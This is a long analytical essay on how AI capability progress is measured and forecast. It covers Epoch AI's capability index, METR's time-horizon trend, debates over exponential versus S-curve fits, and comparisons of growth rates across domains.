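Benchmarks also have different slopes, so a point on the index changes a model's odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The two are equally difficult on the index, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Five points therefore multiply the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

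Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test and calls its scale linear, but warns that other things we care about may not scale linearly with it. Lewis accepts the comparison with IQ but argues that it undermines the claim of linearity. IQ scores follow a bell curve because the test makers fit them to one, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by definition. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. They suggested that the many models released in between had made the later jump seem smaller, or that they had too little data on older models. Lewis thinks there was never any reason to expect the index's intervals to match people's impressions.

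### Benchmarks that follow the models

Benchmark developers design their tasks with current models in mind. According to METR's January note, its staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. Epoch AI looks for unsaturated benchmarks, among other criteria, and saturation depends on the models available at the time.

Lewis worries that a trend in the scores may therefore come partly from the tests. If progress slowed while the questions in each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty, small improvements in the models would produce large rises in score. The index can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but the correction relies on the same logistic shape, shifted and stretched, fitting every benchmark.

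The apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 may be a case of this. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where such models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. METR's suite also mixes different kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions, while most of the others take many steps, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move from the first kind to the second. The same distortion could therefore explain the acceleration in both measures, in which case they are not independent evidence for it.

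The evidence for this is suggestive at best, and Lewis calls it far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the new benchmarks really were sharper and the index had corrected for them properly. WeirdML has a gentle slope and shows no acceleration. This fits his explanation's prediction, but it is only one benchmark.

### How one record gives two curves

The time horizon looks like the best candidate for a ratio scale, since hours have a true zero and everyone understands them. But Lewis points out that a model's horizon is closely tied to its plain score on METR's tasks:

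horizon ≈ c × 10^(k × score)

Here *c* and *k* are constants. Each additional 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon, which makes *k* about 0.05 per point. An increase of 20 points therefore multiplies the horizon by about ten. The table applies this rule to a made-up model that starts with a score of 50% and a horizon of one hour. It also assumes that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling, a rough equivalence Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

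| Score on the tasks | ECI | Time horizon | Hours gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145 | 1 hour | – |
| 56% | 150 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 62% | 155 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 68% | 160 | 8 hours | 4 |
| 74% | 165 | 16 hours | 8 |

If the model moves down one row every four months, its score and its ECI rise linearly while its horizon grows exponentially. Real models behave much like this. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score, and this relationship accounts for 85% of the variation. Their formula implies that the horizon grew about 48-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's figures of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 give a factor of 34, which is fairly close.

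The 6 points per doubling seem to come largely from how METR's tasks are distributed by length. METR says they range from 1 second to more than 20 hours, which is a little over 16 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks, so a model that masters tasks twice as long gains about 6 points, wherever it started.

The exponential is still a real finding, because METR had to discover by experiment that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, and that scores kept rising as new models came out. Lewis's explanation for its shape is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Research on human response times supports this. The times roughly follow a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, and a less able person tends to take a constant multiple of a more able person's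 time. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential gains when measured in hours.

On this account, a task's length depends on the group of people doing it. If METR had hired people who worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long. The doubling time would be the same, so the choice of people has little effect on the trend.

### If capability is measured in hours

If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd, and most people would agree. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426 minutes.

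Both figures are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A rise from 293 minutes to that level would be smaller than all earlier progress combined. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. Since the horizon can fall when a model does better, it is an imperfect measure even of performance on METR's own tasks.

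Better data would not remove the oddity, however, because on any exponential curve the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, and a larger increase adds more than all of it. Lewis notes that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeded all earlier progress, at both 50% and 80% reliability, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

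Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids the absurdity and makes progress look roughly linear again. That fits common sense about people better. A doctoral student in mathematics can solve in an hour what would take most of us weeks, but we don't usually say the student is hundreds of times more capable. Common sense about the size of mental abilities is weak evidence, though. Lewis allows that our intuitions may be logarithmic, as our sense of brightness roughly is, in which case capability could be growing exponentially after all.

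### Forecasts that need no scale of capability

Defenders of the trend can drop the word "capability" and keep the forecast. Hours of work, error rates and costs all have natural units, so they can grow or shrink exponentially. METR says the central results of its original paper are the doubling rate and an extrapolation, to 2030, of when models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Anyone with a suitable set of tasks could check that forecast without defining capability. Hours also allow comparisons between domains, so it makes sense to say that one domain's horizon doubles every 3 months and another's every 20.

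This seems to me the right way to keep most of what is useful in the exponential claim. Lewis similarly recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones and arguing over each in its "native currency". Someone still has to explain why the number matters, though. METR acknowledges that it can't say what an AI with a three-year horizon could do, because most human projects lasting months or longer involve collaboration and METR's tasks involve none.

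Lewis objects least to money as a measure, since people already care about it. But it is only loosely related to the other measures. While the horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of programmers went from finding a slowdown of about 20% to finding a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. A natural unit also doesn't make a trend safe to extend. One commenter on the essay observed that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the rest of the world in about three years.

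The argument also doesn't imply that every scale is equally bad. People can often tell which of two gaps is larger. Lewis's example is that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though nobody has a unit of democracy. Comparisons like this rule out absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the 250th power, but they are too rough to distinguish linear from exponential growth. A better theory might eventually make that possible. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points, and physicists needed better instruments and better theory to arrive at a true scale of temperature.

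### An audit of forecasting evidence

Even a forecast in natural units depends on the measuring instrument staying the same. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the public evidence instead, because the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The audit covers 62 AI systems through 12 August 2026.

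Costa compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on the enlarged suite that replaced them. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that held generally, a horizon that doubled every seven months on the old suite would double every 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. Seven models are too few to estimate this ratio precisely, and the interval barely excludes 1, which would mean that both suites gave the same doubling time. But anyone who joins old and new results into one curve may mistake part of this difference for faster progress.

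Costa's second comparison uses six models that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Costa asked whether the new test only shifted the scores or also stretched the gaps between models. A slope of 1 would mean only a shift. The slope was 0.98 with a logistic link, 1.31 with plain percentages, and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages. The same six pairs of scores can therefore show no stretching or almost twice the gaps, depending on the link function, and the scores alone can't determine which link to use. Costa treats this as a stress test, because the two exams also differ in content.

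The audit's other main finding is that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from one source, METR's time-horizon programme. Weighted by their shares, the sources were equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented ones. METR's figures cover 26 of the systems at two levels of reliability, which would account for all 52 measurements, and the figures for both levels come from the same fitted curve. An error in METR's tasks or methods could therefore affect all 52 measurements at once.

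Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data, so the 73% share describes this sample rather than AI research as a whole. The same caution applies to the finding that only seven systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. None of the 35 open-weight systems (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had a horizon in the audit, although METR has published horizons for some open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The choice of sample less easily explains why estimates of training computing power were unavailable for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026.

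Costa still thinks dated forecasts are possible. A forecaster should state exactly what is being predicted, which version of the benchmark counts, how its scores connect with those of earlier versions, and what software and computing budget the model may use. The forecaster should also say how far the sources depend on one another, and decide in advance how to test the method against past data. "AI will be twice as capable by a given date" is too vague to meet the first condition. "The 50% horizon on METR's current suite will pass 30 hours by a given date" could meet most of the conditions, but METR has no tasks that long.

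## Which curve fits the record of AI progress

METR plots the time horizon of each new frontier model against its release date, on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here *d* is the release date in days, and the horizon doubles every 1/*b* days. On a chart like this, a straight line means exponential growth, an upward bend means faster than exponential growth, and a flattening line means a slowdown.

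The line fits closely. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites METR's report that release dates account for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But METR's data, as charted by the website Globaia, run from a 2-second task in 2019 to almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about 13 doublings. Almost any steady rise over so wide a range would give a high figure, and so would a trend whose rate had changed halfway.

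### Three doubling times from one chart

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on its enlarged set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Yearly growth, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
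| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019, whereas the rows would agree apart from noise if a single exponential described the whole record. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 on the enlarged task set is 107 to 161 days, just below the interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole record on the old tasks. METR gives no interval for the line since 2024, which is fitted to the fewest models.

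Some of the steepening comes from the enlarged task set, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old results with new results for later models.

Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution when they dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people, and instead estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models moved through the easier range largely in 2024, so a trend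 line that starts in 2024 begins with some easy doublings.

Yet growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. The horizon doubled about 3.6 times, or roughly once every three months, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and chose a biased sample of its own peers. This is a serious problem for the horizons but matters less for the doubling time, which depends little on who was timed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human timings matter. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.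 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The growth estimate could still be biased if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short and the horizons of recent models too low, so growth would be even faster than METR's line shows. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this and asked METR for it.

### The limit of the task set

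To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

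A simplified example shows why the estimates become so imprecise. Suppose ten 16-hour tasks determine a model's horizon, and the success curve has a slope of 0.6, METR's reported average. If the model completes five tasks, its horizon is 16 hours. With six it is about 26 hours, and with seven about 43. Two extra successes therefore raise the estimate as much as several months of progress would. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, but METR had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on five of them.

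In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success to be 16 hours or more, and added its warning about measurements above that level. This lower bound can show that the horizon has kept growing, but not whether the growth was on trend, above it or slightly below. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus correctly points out that the limit applies only to 50% success, and that the tasks leave plenty of room to measure the horizon at 80%. The 80% horizon is a better guide near the limit. It is four to six times shorter, so METR's tasks could measure it for another 2 to 2.6 doublings, or eight to ten months at one doubling every four months.

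### Newer figures from METR and Epoch AI

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published on 20 November 2026, reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their performance is becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

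Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results describe how good the models are now, not how fast they are improving, so they don't show that the models' judgement is getting better slowly. They do mean that the exponential in METR's chart comes from tasks whose answers a program can check.

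Epoch AI's index also reached a new high in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, so the best score rose by an average of 14 points a year. In the 15 months after the release of GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, the best score rose by 24 points, or about 19 a year. At 14 points a year, it would have reached only 167 or 168. But this faster rise depends heavily on one model, and earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index. Globaia leaves open whether November's jump was a one-off.

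Epoch AI's rough rule is that 5 points equal one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year correspond to a doubling every 130 days, which matches METR's trend since 2023, and 19 points a year correspond to a doubling every 95 days, which is close to METR's trend since 2024. The two measures therefore still give roughly the same pace.

METR found a sharper change when it examined Anthropic's models from the inside, including unreleased ones. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores rose by about 15 points a year up to October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that. The newer rate is 1.9 times the older one, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. This lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, because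 part of its faster progress was then catching up. If the competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, however, it understates the change.

A steeper line is also hard to distinguish from a one-time jump. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the old slope before and after it, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR is more cautious. Infobae reports its warning that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

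### A rival S-curve

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that a slowdown fitted METR's data at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by this fit the fastest growth was already over.

They also built a model with two parts, because developers had added a second source of improvement in late 2024:

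h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base ability *b* comes from the first stages of training, and *r* is the extra ability that comes from training a model to reason, which is zero for models without that training. Both change with the release date *d*, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the statistical model multiplies the parts, better reasoning helps more when the base is stronger. Ge and colleagues tried logistic curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made by joining polynomials) for *b* and *r*. With logistic curves, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026.

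The comparison used mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the fitted and measured horizons. The sizes of the errors imply that the horizons are in minutes, so the square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
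| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, spline | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison that the single logistic curve appears to win easily favours it in several ways. First, squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the latest models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds 299 to the sum of squares, while a 10% error on an early GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, adds 0.3. A curve could put that GPT-4's horizon at a few seconds and raise the mean squared error over 15 models by only about 2. METR fits its curve by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, not the squared errors in the table, so that missing by a factor of two counts equally in 2019 and 2025.

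The table compares fitting methods as well as curves, as its two exponentials show. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ approaches zero, so it should be able to fit at least about as well as METR's exponential. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

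Ge and colleagues also measured the errors on the same models they had used to fit the curves. A curve with more adjustable constants will usually do better on such a test, whether or not it predicts anything. They acknowledge both problems. They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* and adds a call for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

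### How the curves did on later models

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the single curve is 6 June 2025. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 one of 109 minutes in July. The curve was therefore near 100 minutes at its inflection point, so its ceiling must be near 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

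Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above that ceiling. METR had published its horizon of 289 minutes seven weeks before the paper appeared, though the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes the ceiling. Opus 4.6 was a clearer test, with a horizon of about 12 hours that METR published just over two weeks after the date on the paper. The enlarged set of tasks tends to give recent models longer horizons, so it is fair to raise the ceiling too. Raising it by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, brings it to about five hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more was at least three times the raised ceiling.

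The table below applies the same test to METR's own trend lines. It starts from Opus 4.5, with its corrected horizon of 293 minutes, and extends each of METR's January trends by 283 days to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Curve | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve, ceiling raised by 55% | about 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 130.8 days | 22 hours |
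| Doubling every 88.6 days | 45 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about a working week (40 hours) |

The fastest trend comes closest to the figure for Astra, but the horizon of Opus 4.5 was too uncertain to settle which of the two faster trends is right. If that horizon was 10.4 hours, the top of its interval, doubling every 130.8 days would give 47 hours. The seven-month trend would give 28 hours, which is still too low. The figure for Astra is also a round number from a different set of tasks, so a gap of a few hours isn't meaningful.

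*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast by someone at METR for the time horizon at the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would stay below about 40. The old trend had suggested slightly under 20 hours, but the forecaster went higher in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within the first two months of the year, and a horizon of one working week for Astra would be near the top of the forecast range.

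The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026. But it also has a ceiling. By 6 June 2026 both parts had reached at least half of their maximum, so each could at most double after that, and the horizon could at most quadruple. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six hours on that date, so the model's ceiling is at most about 25 hours. Astra appears to have passed it.

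These results count against the particular ceilings that Ge and colleagues fitted. They don't show that growth will never level off.

### What a series of S-curves can explain

Ge and colleagues suggest that the long exponential may really be a series of S-curves, in which one technology takes over as another runs out. They prove a theorem about a simplified case, the product of *k* logistic curves whose inflection points are a distance *α* apart (at least 2):

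f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Up to time zero the product grows like e^(kx), a pure exponential. After the last inflection point it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. In between it follows roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The product of three curves doubles every 0.23 units of time at first, while all three grow exponentially. The doubling time rises to about 0.35 after the first inflection, when only two curves are still growing fast, and to about 0.69 after the second. Growth stops soon after the third. Progress continues after the first technology levels off, but the exponential rate drops with each inflection.

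In METR's record so far, doubling times have instead become shorter. A product of plain logistic curves cannot produce this pattern, because each curve rises more and more slowly on a logarithmic scale, and multiplying the curves adds their logarithms, so their product slows too. The theorem therefore explains how growth could last longer than any single technology, but not how it could speed up.

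The two-part model can explain a speed-up because of the 1 in its formula. While γ₂·r is small compared with 1, improvements in reasoning barely affect the total, but once γ₂·r becomes large, they feed almost fully into the growth rate. This version of the argument depends on new technologies arriving in time, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

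### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested competing curves on data that had not been used to fit them. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each cut-off. This is much closer to real forecasting than measuring how well a curve fits the points used to draw it.

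The study, published in April, used four measures of progress: Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The candidates were:

- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a straight line with at most one bend;
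- four curves that accelerate (a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential);
- a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

The time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line represents ordinary exponential growth. An exponential curve on that scale would mean that the doubling time kept shrinking.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on the first three measures. Two separate lines gave the best predictions across them, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope roughly two to three times as steep afterwards. If this fit is right, the time horizon grew exponentially both before and after the change, but faster after it. Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The results held whether it used only record-setting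 models, all the main releases or daily values.

The arrival of reasoning models also does not clearly explain the acceleration, because developers made several changes within the same few months. They began to spend more computing power on each answer, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had their models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. Sharper new benchmarks may also have produced some of the acceleration, as Lewis suggests.

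None of the eight candidate curves levels off towards a ceiling. The separate lines and the line with a bend could have shown slower growth, but not an S-curve. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up after 2024, but much weaker evidence about whether it will slow down later.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated because developers have not focused on this setting in recent training, but warns that it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found that one curve fitted the benchmark well from June 2023 to February 2026 when results were expressed as human working time. That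 analysis used language models' estimates of how long the tasks would take people and had no real timings to check them against.

The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Laboratories have worked hard on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way. This matters more to the claim that all capabilities improve together than the choice between a quadratic and a pair of lines.

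### Whether anyone can call a slowdown in advance

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential must eventually end but argues that this gives little indication of when. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) The essay lists trends that forecasters kept expecting to flatten. Year after year, official energy outlooks forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, but they kept falling. The essay ranks the curve by Ge and colleagues first among its examples because the next model disproved it.

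These examples show that predicting the end of a trend is difficult, but they were chosen because the forecasters were wrong. The essay doesn't count correct predictions of a slowdown, so we can't use it to estimate how often such predictions fail.

The history of other technologies supports both sides. Under Moore's law, transistor counts grew exponentially for decades, doubling about every two years through many changes in manufacturing. METR's trend is more than three times as fast, even with a seven-month doubling time. How long a trend lasts is a separate question from how steep it is.

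According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. This series of S-curves ended for economic as well as physical reasons, so a forecast of AI progress also depends on whether investors will pay for the next generation.

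When nobody understands what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted *a* years, the chance that it will last at least *s* more is

P = a / (a + s)

The essay dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Its formula gives that trend a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years. But the answer depends on which trend one means. The faster growth that came with reasoning models is only about two years old, so the same formula gives it a 50% chance of lasting another two. The older, slower trend could continue after the faster one ends. The formula also assumes near-total ignorance, and the essay says it is unclear what its assumed distribution would mean for AI.

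Knowing what causes progress should allow better forecasts than such a rule. During its assessment of Anthropic, METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of a major one that would stop progress within the next 12 months. This finding is a better reason to expect another year of growth than the shape of any curve. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and that METR has no confidence in its conclusion.

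## How fast different domains improve

Most long records of AI progress cover programming and mathematics, so a forecast about every capability also needs growth rates from other domains. In July 2025, METR published a comparison of time horizons in science questions, computer use, self-driving cars and several other domains. In most of them, time horizons were growing about as fast as in programming. This included computer use, although it was about two years behind programming. Tesla's self-driving software was improving several times more slowly.

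### Horizons from published scores

METR used nine existing benchmarks instead of giving the models new tasks. Each had public scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long its tasks take people. METR's usual method requires each model's results on individual tasks, but most leaderboards give only one overall percentage per model.

Some benchmarks publish results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks. For these, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope to the results. Other benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict the model's actual score. On multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

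Assuming the wrong slope can distort the estimated horizon. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 5 minutes and half take 80. A score of 50% then implies a horizon of 20 minutes, whatever the slope. A score of 80% implies about 2 hours 40 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but only about 1 hour 40 minutes if it is 1.2. METR saw this error when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with a slope much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut overstated the best models' horizons and the rate of growth, but METR had enough data there to use the full method. On METR's own tasks, the two methods usually agreed within 25%, and always within a factor of two.

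The human times were often rough. For LiveCodeBench, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For MATH, a set of contest problems, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. The estimated growth rate would stay the same if all the times were off by the same factor, but would change if only the hard problems took longer than he assumed. METR therefore treats each benchmark's result as noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

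Driving needed a different method. METR counted an hour on the road without the driver having to take over as success at an hour-long task. Its data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two tracking apps. METR converted the average distance between takeovers into time, assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random at a steady rate, with an average gap of *k* minutes, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is

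P = e^(−t/k)

This falls to one half when *t* is about 0.69*k*. A car whose driver takes over once an hour on average therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

### Where a time horizon makes no sense

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

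Video understanding failed this test. The length of a video is a poor measure of the work needed to answer a question about it, since a person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in much less than an hour. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. If video length did measure work, a 2024 model would be able to do nearly 17 hours of it.

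METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that contain the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length. A long programming task, by contrast, consists of many steps, any of which can go wrong.

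Price was no better a guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, what a job paid had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. The link between length and difficulty can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, longer questions were harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most of them right. For the best models on such a test, the percentage of correct answers is more informative than a horizon.

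### What the comparison found

The best models had similar time horizons on science questions, mathematics and coding, ranging from 50 to 200 minutes and doubling every 2 to 6 months. METR's own tasks fell in the middle of the range, so its software trend was not an outlier.

On computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, and its tasks are short. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) put the median time for people at about 112 seconds and their success rate at about 73%, while the best AI system at the time scored 42.5%. One suspected cause was inaccurate clicking, which OSWorld's developers had found in more than 75% of the failures they examined. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

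Computer use was at a low level but improving about as fast as the cluster. Ho expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of 2025, which would be a very fast rise from 42.5%. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that horizons on harder, more realistic tasks would be shorter by a constant factor but would grow at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower growth on tasks closer to economically valuable work. METR's result for computer use, published two months later, matches Kwa's prediction.

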